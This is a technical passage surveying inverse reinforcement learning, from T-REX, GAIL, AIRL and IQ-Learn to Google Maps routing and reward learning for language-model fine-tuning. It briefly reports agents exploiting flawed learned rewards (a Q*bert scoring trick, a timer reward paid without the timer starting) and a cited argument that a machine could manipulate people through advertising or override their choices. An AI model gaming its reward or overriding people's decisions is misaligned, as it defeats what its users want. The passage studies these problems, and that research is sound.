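T-REX did not need perfect rankings. When online workers compared videos of the demonstrations, they ordered 63 to 88% of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With recordings of human novices, ranked by true score, it beat the best human in three of five games.

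T-REX agents sometimes scored highly even though the learned reward was wrong. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the agent happened to discover a repeatable trick for scoring points. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning.

A ranking supplies normative information that behaviour lacks. If the habitual driver says that a trip by SABG was better than one by SAG, ten minutes must be worth less than $2 to them, which rules out the estimate of $3.71. This works only if the driver is better at judging trips than at choosing them.

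Labelling each demonstration a success or a failure is a coarser kind of judgement. Brown and colleagues describe a method by Shiarlis and colleagues (2016) that extends maximum entropy IRL with linear features. The method searches for a policy that matches the feature expectations of the successful demonstrations but not those of the failed ones.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

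In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, proposed a method that needs neither a ranking nor a model of how people err. The observer only states, for each demonstrator k, an upper limit εₖ on how far they fall short of the best policy. With linear features, the limit becomes a condition on the weights:

max over π of w · μ(π) − w · μₖ ≤ εₖ

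The method keeps the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator.

The habitual driver averages 25 minutes and $2.10 a trip. If we know that their habit costs at most 50 cents a trip, they could value ten minutes at anything from $1.20 to $2.80. A second driver has the same preferences but the opposite habit, and takes SBG automatically on half of all days. The same limit gives a range of $0.20 to $1.80. Because the two drivers err in opposite directions, combining their ranges leaves only $1.20 to $1.80, which includes the true value of $1.50.

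Maximum entropy IRL does much worse on the two logs combined. SABG is the least common route in the combined data, with 30% of trips compared with 35% for each of the others. The fitted weights are w = (−0.46, −0.31), which describe people who enjoy delays and tolls. Apart from scale, this is the true reward with its sign reversed.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that the recovered rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the stated limits are small. They also prove that the rewards can be nearly right when every demonstrator is poor, provided that for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit excludes it.

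They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured error as how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the recovered reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for maximum entropy IRL. In a small language-model test with five demonstrators who each knew one arithmetic tool, their method ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one in about 75% of cases.

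This method can fail if the limits are too tight. If we had said that the first driver's habit costs at most 20 cents a trip, the range would have been $1.80 to $2.20, which excludes the true value. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but acknowledge that a more principled way to set them is still needed.

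### Learning human values by watching people

Some researchers hope that machines could learn what people value by observing what they do, and then use those values to make new decisions.

One argument for inferring rewards from behaviour is that it has worked in practice. Economists have long inferred preferences by assuming that people choose rationally, and Google Maps has used IRL to improve its routes. According to Rawat and Rust, a study of Danish car buyers concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off while raising revenue and cutting emissions. In such narrow settings, analysts know people's main options and can compare some predictions with later behaviour.

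Irrational behaviour can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), a person must risk falling into a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference, but an optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. The observer has to know the person is optimistic to interpret that choice correctly. Skalse and Abate report that in Chan and colleagues' experiments, wrong models of people led to large errors in the inferred reward, and these errors shrank as the models improved.

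No one has a complete model of human choice, and a model that fits past behaviour perfectly can still be seriously wrong. The welfare claim about Danish taxes, for instance, assumes that people's car purchases reflect what is good for them by their own standards. If many buyers underestimate running costs, the model could predict sales well but misjudge who would benefit.

This problem is worse when the machine influences people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows manipulative advertisements and then concludes from the sales that people like the products. They also show that a machine maximising an irrational person's reward can achieve more of it by overriding the person's choices, unless its objective protects the person's right to decide.

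Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of data on people's behaviour is enough to infer their values without assumptions about how they choose. Their result doesn't rule out methods that state their assumptions and test them against other evidence. Such methods are most credible where people can correct the inferred values before a machine acts on them. A driver can easily reject the claim that ten minutes are worth $3.71 to them, but few people could check a reward function that covered everything they care about.

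## When the features or the dynamics are not known

Even with a perfect model of how the demonstrator chooses, an observer who uses the wrong features can infer the wrong reward, and one who doesn't know the dynamics can't plan. In the road network, the map gives both the features and the dynamics. An engineer who wants a robot to fly or walk usually has to guess the features and learn the dynamics by experiment.

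### Features chosen by hand

Suppose the observer of the road network leaves out the toll. The routes then differ only in time, and SABG, at thirty minutes, lies between the other two. Any positive weight on time makes SAG the best route and any negative weight makes SBG the best, so the steady driver's choice of SABG is optimal only if the weight is zero. For the varying driver, maximum entropy IRL also returns a weight of zero. With that weight, it predicts that the driver takes each route on a third of days, for an average of thirty minutes, the same as in the log. The observer would conclude that a driver who values ten minutes at $1.50 doesn't care about time. Leaving out time instead of the toll reduces the toll weight from 2.20 to 0.09.

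The model without the toll matches the average of every feature in its reward, but it predicts that the driver takes SABG on 33% of days, while the actual figure is 60%. It also predicts an average toll of $1.33, while the driver pays $1.20. Comparing the model with the log on measurements outside the reward is therefore an easy way to look for missing features. This check can still miss a feature, since leaving out the bakery had no effect on the fit.

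A duplicated feature can cause wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose every ten minutes of driving burns a litre of fuel, and the observer includes both time and fuel as features. The log determines only the sum of their weights, 3.30, which a small penalty on squared weights splits evenly without worsening the fit. Then the roadworks between A and B add twenty minutes of waiting with the engine off. With all the weight on time, the model predicts one trip in 487 by SABG. With the even split, it predicts one in 19, and with all the weight on fuel, it predicts no change. Refitting without the penalty from several starting weights reveals the problem, because the two weights change from run to run while their sum stays the same.

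Bad scaling mainly affects the fitting. If the observer counts tolls in cents, the first gradient step from zero weights, with a step size of 1, sets the toll weight to 13.3 for each cent instead of 0.13 for each dollar. The model then predicts SBG on almost every trip, and the next step overshoots so far in the other direction that the model predicts SAG. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation usually prevents this.

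The best-known success with hand-chosen features is a model helicopter. *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) describes the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed and the first autonomous "funnels", which are fast sideways circles with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. The reward had 24 features: squared errors in position, orientation and speed, squared control inputs, squared changes in those inputs, and squared errors accumulated over time. In a test of twelve circuits, the helicopter stayed within about 1.5 metres of the intended path on average, which expert pilots can keep up for one or two circuits at most.

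The team found some of these features through failures. Early controllers switched rapidly between low and high inputs, so the team added a penalty on changes in input. The first flip controller still oscillated on the real helicopter, although the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty. Without a feature for accumulated heading error, the helicopter drifted 20 to 40 degrees off its heading in the funnels, and the controllers often failed entirely. Adding a feature for accumulated position error did not help, and a large weight on it often made the controllers unstable.

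IRL played a limited part in this success. The team ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a pilot's flights, but the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly. This isn't surprising, since the weights in each round are only corrections to the current mixture of policies. So the team set the weights by hand, adjusting those for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later taught a helicopter "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, from demonstrations of simpler in-place flips.

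### Learning the form of the reward

Several methods build the features themselves. In 2007, Ratliff and colleagues extended maximum margin planning with boosting. In each round, the algorithm trains a simple predictor to distinguish places on the planned route from places on the demonstrated one, and adds the predictor's output to the reward as a new feature. Regression trees divide the states by simple tests, such as whether a road's toll exceeds $2, and give each group its own reward. In 2011, Sergey Levine and colleagues used Gaussian processes, which assume that states with similar measurements have similar rewards and learn from the data which measurements matter. According to *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), engineers still had to design good inputs for boosting and Gaussian processes.

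Deep maximum entropy IRL, which Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner introduced in 2015, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network r_θ. The gradient of the log-likelihood becomes

Σ [ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇r_θ(s, a)

where ρ_E is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and ρ_θ is how often the current model does. The varying driver uses the road from A to B on 60% of days, while a model with zero reward everywhere uses it on 33%. The difference, +0.27, is the largest for any road, so training raises that road's reward fastest. Gleave and Toyer point out that a nonlinear reward no longer has the justification of matching feature expectations at maximum entropy. It still maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, and it seems to work well in practice.

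A more flexible reward function also creates more ambiguity, because more rewards can fit the same demonstrations. A linear reward could not be ln 3 for the road from A to B and 0 for every other road. A network with time and toll as inputs could learn this reward, because that road is the only one with a one-dollar toll. The reward fits the varying driver's log perfectly, but it describes someone who is indifferent to delay and likes paying a one-dollar toll.

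### Unknown dynamics and the cost of planning

Most of the fitting methods plan again after each change to the reward. According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of the backward calculation takes about |A||S|² operations if any state can follow any other, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. Describing a helicopter's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation takes at least 12 numbers. Allowing only ten values for each gives at least a trillion states.

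Abbeel and colleagues learned the helicopter's dynamics from data, starting with a few minutes in which a pilot moved each control back and forth. They found a controller that worked in a simulation of the learned dynamics, tested it on the helicopter and, if it failed, added the test flight to the data and tried again. They never needed more than three rounds. This approach depends on a model that is accurate wherever the controller takes the helicopter.

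The learner can instead act in the real environment or a simulator and use the recorded runs in place of a model. Four methods from 2016 to 2021 do this in different ways.

### Guided cost learning

Maximum entropy IRL needs the soft-optimal policy's average features after every change to the reward. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016, estimates this average from trajectories that some other policy q produced. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the method corrects for the difference by weighting each trajectory:

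w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / q(τ)

Here r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, and q(τ) is the probability that q produces the trajectory. The estimate is the weighted average of the sampled trajectories' features, or of the reward's gradients if the reward is a neural network.

For example, with the fitted weights for the varying driver and a policy q that uses each route on a third of days, the three routes get weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 1. The weighted averages are 3.0 for time and $1.20 for tolls. These equal the soft-optimal policy's totals, and computing them requires no planning.

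The estimate becomes unreliable if q rarely visits the important trajectories. If q takes SABG on only 1% of days and divides the rest evenly, there is a 37% chance that 100 sampled trips include no SABG at all, and the estimated toll is then about $1.50. If one does occur, it counts about 150 times as much as any other trip. Guided cost learning therefore keeps improving q:

1. Run q and record its trajectories.
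2. Adjust the reward using the demonstrations and the weighted trajectories.
3. Train q for a few steps of reinforcement learning on the new reward, plus a bonus for entropy, and go back to step 1.

The weights correct for the remaining difference, so q never has to be fully optimal. In practice, Finn and colleagues also mixed q with an approximation of the demonstrator's behaviour and used a reward network suited to tasks with a goal. The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics.

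### GAIL: matching behaviour with a classifier

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, took a method for generating realistic images and applied it to behaviour. GAIL trains a policy π alongside a classifier D, called the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given state and action came from the learner and not the demonstrator. The objective is

min over π of max over D of E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

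where E_π averages over the learner's behaviour, E_E averages over the demonstrator's, and H is causal entropy. Training alternates between three steps:

1. Run the policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator to separate them from the demonstrator's.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, with −log D(s, a) as the reward, and go back to step 1.

The table shows the rewards after step 2 for a learner that starts by taking each route of the road network on a third of the days. These rewards assume an ideal discriminator that receives equal numbers of trips from the learner and the varying driver.

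| Road | Driver's use | Learner's use | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| S to B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| A to G | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| A to B | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.03 |
| B to G | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

SABG now earns 2.61 in total and the other two routes 1.26 each, so the learner takes SABG more often, as it should.

GAIL matches the occupancy measure, the set of expected action counts that LPAL solves for. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches only the totals of the chosen features, while GAIL in effect treats every state-action pair as its own feature, so no one has to choose features. Ho and Ermon showed that, with an ideal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, minus the entropy term. The divergence is zero only when the two measures are equal,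 in which case the policies agree in every state the demonstrator visits.

Ho and Ermon derived this from IRL. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) summarises their result, running IRL with a penalty on the reward function, and then reinforcement learning on the resulting reward, yields the policy that minimises the distance between its occupancy measure and the demonstrator's, minus the policy's entropy. The penalty determines which distance is used. A constant penalty would require the occupancy measures to match exactly, which is intractable in large environments. GAIL's penalty gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

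The result is a policy rather than a usable reward because, once training succeeds, the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. Its output is then 0.5 everywhere, as Fu and colleagues note, so every road earns 0.69 regardless of its time or toll. A planner that used this reward would take SABG every day, even during the roadworks, but only because SABG has three roads and the other routes have two.

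This artefact also occurs in practice. An always-positive reward favours staying in the task, and an always-negative one favours ending it early. Gleave and Toyer cite Kostrikov and colleagues, who got a simulated one-legged robot to hop with seeming competence by giving it the same positive reward for every step until it fell. A method can therefore do well on such a task without learning anything from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing methods on runs of fixed length.

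### AIRL: separating the reward from the shaping

Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) to end with a usable reward. Its discriminator, which here gives the probability that an action came from the demonstrator, has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

The learner's own probability π(a | s) is known, so only f has to be learned. The training loop is the same as GAIL's except that the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is again 0.5 everywhere, but now this implies f = log π_E, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. f therefore retains information about the demonstrator even though the discriminator can no longer tell the two policies apart.

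Unfortunately, log π_E is the log-policy reward, which handles changed roads as badly as a clone. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second part has the form of potential shaping, so it can absorb the value of future states and leave the reward in g. Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is decomposable, their term for an environment whose states are all linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

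These conditions are demanding. The helicopter's reward depends on more than the state, because it includes penalties on the control inputs. In the road network, we can make the reward depend only on the state by treating each road as a state, but the network is still not decomposable because no road leads to both the road from S to A and a road out of A. AIRL therefore can't detect a change that adds 5 to the reward for the road from S to A and subtracts 5 from the reward for each road out of A. If the driver could also stay on any road for another step, the links would connect all the states. Being able to stay put helped with the mouse in the maze for a similar reason.

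In random environments with 16 states, AIRL recovered the true reward when g depended only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, the learned reward was almost useless under new dynamics. Fu and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's reward scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the original ant scored −59, which means it failed to move forward.

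Restricting g to depend only on the state can hurt performance on the original task. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. GAIL scored 1,643 and the demonstrator 1,811.

Later work often criticised AIRL. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collect three complaints: AIRL imitates poorly, its rewards transfer poorly, and its theory assumes too much. They attribute part of the transfer problem to soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for training the policy that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. They prove that if the demonstrator maximises reward alone, using soft actor-critic adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. This is another case of fitting the wrong model of the demonstrator.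 They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm whose objective has no entropy bonus and using soft actor-critic only to train the new policy.

Zhang and colleagues also propose replacing decomposability with the condition that P − I has rank |S| − 1, where P is the matrix of transitions under the optimal policy. This condition can't be sufficient, because the road network satisfies it, since every trip ends at G, but the shift of 5 described above still goes undetected.

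*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) tested transfer on five simulated robots with altered dynamics. Adversarial methods such as AIRL learned rewards that led to better policies when the study added a penalty to encourage causal invariance.

### IQ-Learn: one function in place of two

Adversarial training can be unstable, because the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this by learning only a function Q of states and actions. With σ = 1, the soft Bellman equations give the soft-optimal policy and the state values V from Q. With deterministic dynamics, the objective is

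maximise over Q: E_E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)) ] − E[V(s₀)]

The expression inside φ is the reward that Q implies, and φ penalises large rewards. IQ-Learn can take all its data from the demonstrations, so it also works without an environment to interact with.

The penalty matters a great deal, because IQ-Learn would be almost the same as behavioural cloning if φ(x) = x. The values of successive states would then cancel along each trajectory, leaving the discounted sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded actions. *SequenceMatch* (2023), which extends Garg and colleagues' derivation, describes a family of such penalties, each corresponding to a different distance between occupancy measures. IQ-Learn did well in Bajgar and colleagues' Atari tests, but the reward it implies is only one of the many that fit, and the objective does not remove the shaping.

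### GRACE: rewards written as code

A neural network's reward is hard to inspect. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, have a language model write the reward as a Python program instead:

1. The language model reads some demonstrations and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. A program scores each function with AIRL's classification objective, which is high if the demonstrator's states earn more than other states. It picks functions with good scores, and the language model rewrites them after seeing examples they got wrong. The best functions survive, and the cycle repeats for up to 100 generations.
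3. If necessary, an agent trains on the best function, and its runs become new counterexamples.

In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions, GRACE used 8 demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000. The table gives success rates, with an agent trained on the true reward for comparison.

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
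| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Sort two balls by colour | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One reward for many tasks | 92% when written by GRACE, 95% when true | 31% | 92% |

These tasks end on success, so the team labelled only the last state of each demonstration as good, which gave both methods a hint about where to find the goal. GRACE did less well when the state was a long list of numbers. On a simulated humanoid robot, its best average score was 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations.

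Readable code makes some errors easy to find. In the two-door task, GRACE often wrote rewards that ignored the order in which the agent had to open the doors. Its reward for setting a timer on an Android phone gives the full 100 points as soon as the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer has not started, according to a comment in the code. Someone who wants a running timer can see the problem and fix it. The reward for the hopping robot is less informative. It gives bonuses for negative values of numbered measurements because the demonstrator's values are typically negative. This describes how the demonstrator differs from the learner but doesn't identify a goal.

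### Google Maps

The largest published use of IRL has known dynamics, but its features were poor and planning took a lot of computation. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred route preferences on a world map with 200 million states, one for each road segment. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on another 10 million, all from a two-week period.

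The Google team wanted a reward rather than a policy because users can ask for a route to anywhere. A table of rewards needs one number for each turn, whatever the destination. A table of policies or action values needs a separate set of numbers for every destination, which is why the team did not use GAIL or IQ-Learn. With a reward, Google can also compute the value of each segment once, store it, and use an ordinary route planner to find routes.

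Four changes made the training feasible:

- **Regions.** The team divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each in parallel.
- **A better starting point.** Maximum entropy IRL normally works outwards from the destination, so it needs many steps to reach distant roads. Starting from the value of the best route from every segment, which a standard planner finds cheaply, made training 16% faster.
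- **A limited horizon.** Their algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), models the driver's choices as soft-optimal for the next H steps and assumes the best route after that. H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL's model of the driver, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.
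- **A smaller graph.** Merging segments that have only one exit, and splitting junctions that have unusually many, made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

The limited horizon also avoids a failure that can't occur in the road network, which has no loops. On a real map, a driver could circle the block any number of times, and maximum entropy IRL gives every such route some probability. If the rewards are too close to zero, the number of long routes grows faster than their probabilities shrink, and the sum over routes becomes infinite.

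Even so, the final model took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, spread over many processors. The table shows how often the predicted route exactly matched the driver's in nine test areas.

| Method | Reward | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned | Travel time and penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy | Linear | 45.2% | 49.1% |
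| Maximum entropy | Neural network | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| Maximum entropy | One number per segment | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| RHIP | Network plus one number per segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is relative to the hand-tuned routes. For cars worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The 24.1% gain was for mopeds and scooters, for which the team had no worldwide data. About half of all drivers still deviated somewhere from the predicted route.

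Most of the gain over a linear reward came from giving each segment its own parameter, and these account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network hardly helped, so the main limitation was probably information missing from the features. RHIP was only about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the next-best IRL method, and the evidence for that difference was weak.

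The extra numbers can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a good route as private property because of a gate that is never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the penalty. This improves the routes, but the number reflects a mistake in the data, not a preference for gates. It also applies only to that segment, so these corrections can't be used in another city.

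The demonstrations came from people using Google's navigation. Many of them were probably following its suggestions, so the inferred preferences may partly reflect the old routing system.

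## Inferring rewards from demonstrations for language models

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as an MDP without a reward function. The state is the text so far, including the user's question. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the dynamics append it to the text. If the text is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is always "The color of the sky is". Engineers therefore know the dynamics exactly, whereas they have to learn a helicopter's from flight data. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. With a discount factor of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300, while a lower factor favours short answers.

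Developers usually train a model on good answers by supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning that raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. Adversarial methods such as AIRL instead penalise the model for producing answers that the demonstrator would be unlikely to give.

### What IRL can add to fine-tuning

The main argument for inferring a driver's reward was that the roads might change. That argument is weaker for language models, because appending a token works the same way in every task. Potential shaping also does little harm, for the same reason.

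Another advantage of IRL is that the learned reward can score any answer a language model writes. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses only the demonstrator's text, so the model gets no feedback on its own answers, and its errors can compound. The reward can also be used to pick the best of several answers when the model is answering a user.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, while most demonstrations contain only the answer. To clone such a demonstration, a developer would need to add up the answer's probability over every possible line of reasoning. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, point out that this sum has far too many terms to compute. With a reward for answers, the model can try different lines of reasoning and keep those that lead to good answers.

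For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the result. No program can reliably check the quality of a poem or a grant application, but there are plenty of good examples of both.

The usual way to get a reward for such tasks is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, using the same formula for comparisons as T-REX. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on those scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and fits the language model to the comparisons directly. Sun and van der Schaar count both methods as IRL in a broad sense, since both infer what people want from their choices. Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, and each comparison includes a worse answer. A method that learns from demonstrations has to get its bad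 examples elsewhere, usually from the model itself, because demonstrations contain only good answers.

### The reward inside a fine-tuned model

IQ-Learn, which learns action values from demonstrations, becomes almost the same as cloning when it places no penalty on large rewards. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that for language models without discounting the two are exactly the same. For one demonstrated answer, IQ-Learn's objective is then

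Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

Adding and subtracting V(sₜ) at each token gives

Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)] + Σ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

Each term of the first sum is log π(aₜ | sₜ), by the definition of a soft-optimal policy. The second sum telescopes to V(s₀) because the final value is zero, since nothing follows the end of the answer. V(s₀) cancels, which leaves Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ), the fine-tuning objective.

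The soft Bellman equations then connect the fine-tuned model's probabilities to a reward r:

log π(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The log-probabilities are the log-policy reward, which differs from r only by potential shaping. Maximising this reward plus entropy would return the same model, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning has recovered what the demonstrator wanted.

Without the entropy bonus, the model can change, but not necessarily for the better. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total and short answers win. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline:

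r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_ref(a | s)

Here π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_ref is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 0.4 to 0.5 in the second half gets a reward of ln 1.25 = 0.22, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. Training on this reward pushes the model further in the direction that fine-tuning was already taking it. The halfway copy worked best. An early copy is a weak baseline that inflates the rewards, while a late one is so similar to the final model that the rewards are small.

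Their training method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and save the halfway copy.
2. Let the fine-tuned model answer the same prompts.
3. Compute r̂ for each token, and credit each token with the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the answer.
4. Make tokens with high credit more likely, and go back to step 2 with the updated model.

Li and colleagues used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned models. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, counting each tie as half a win.

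| Model | Full method | One reward at the end of the answer | No baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 48.1% |

On two other sets of prompts, the full method won 57 to 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which uses a scale of 1 to 10, it scored 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than fine-tuning alone. In nearly every test, it also beat two other methods that use only demonstrations.

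The baseline may overcorrect for length. Tokens drawn from the fine-tuned model earn a reward of zero or more on average, so longer answers tend to earn more. People often prefer long answers, as Sun and van der Schaar note, and reward models learn that preference. If GPT-4o also favors long answers, some of the gain may come from length.

The paper's theory also gives only limited support for the method. One theorem bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy, but it assumes a penalty on the reward, whereas the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no penalty. Another result guarantees a true improvement only if the gain in r̂ exceeds 2H times the largest error in the reward for any token, where H is the maximum length. With a maximum length of 500 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, the gain would have to exceed 10.

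### R-AIRL: a reward for steps of reasoning

Dense-Path REINFORCE fixes its reward before reinforcement learning begins. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduced R-AIRL, which instead keeps training a critic as the policy changes. R-AIRL needs demonstrations that include the reasoning.

1. The model writes eight solutions to each question.
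2. A program sorts solutions into two groups. The good group contains the demonstrations and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad group contains the model's other solutions and copies of the demonstrations with errors inserted.
3. The critic, a second language model, learns to estimate the probability D that a token belongs to a good solution.
4. Each solution earns the average of log D − log(1 − D) over its tokens, as in AIRL. The model becomes more likely to write solutions that earn more than the average of their group of eight, and the loop repeats.

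If all demonstrations were in one group and all the model's solutions in the other, the critic could separate them by writing style. Sorting the model's solutions by final answer puts its style in both groups, and adding corrupted copies of the demonstrations puts the demonstrator's style in both.

Fanconi and colleagues trained the critic to judge every token, every fifteenth token or only the last one. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly when the critic judged only the last token. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions from many fields, and MedReason contains medical questions.

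| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Reinforcement learning with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
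| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K are clearly larger than the margins of error, which are about two points. With Llama, R-AIRL did worse than fine-tuning on the other two tasks. Reinforcement learning with a checker did best in every case. Judging every token made training less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K fell to 38.4%.

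R-AIRL compares the model's final answers with the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's answers are right, this comparison serves as an external checker, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as not using one. A smaller Qwen model got 56% of GSM8K questions right with the comparison and 31% without it. The experiments therefore don't show that R-AIRL would work for essays or poems, where two good answers rarely match.

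Unlike a checker, the critic can score solutions to new questions whose answers no one knows. Using the critic to pick one of 16 solutions was more accurate than picking at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points. The critic can also help locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the largest drop in reward. With a critic that scored every token, the largest drop came within one token of the error in 48 to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. The critic had been trained on the same kinds of errors, so it may do less well on a model's natural mistakes.

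### RARO: comparing answers with the demonstrator's

Cai and colleagues' method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), needs only questions and demonstrated answers. A single language model acts as both policy and critic:

1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it reads this answer alongside the demonstrated one, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes to be the demonstrator's or calls a tie.
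3. The critic earns 1 for a correct pick and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. Half of the critic's comparisons come from a store of earlier answers.

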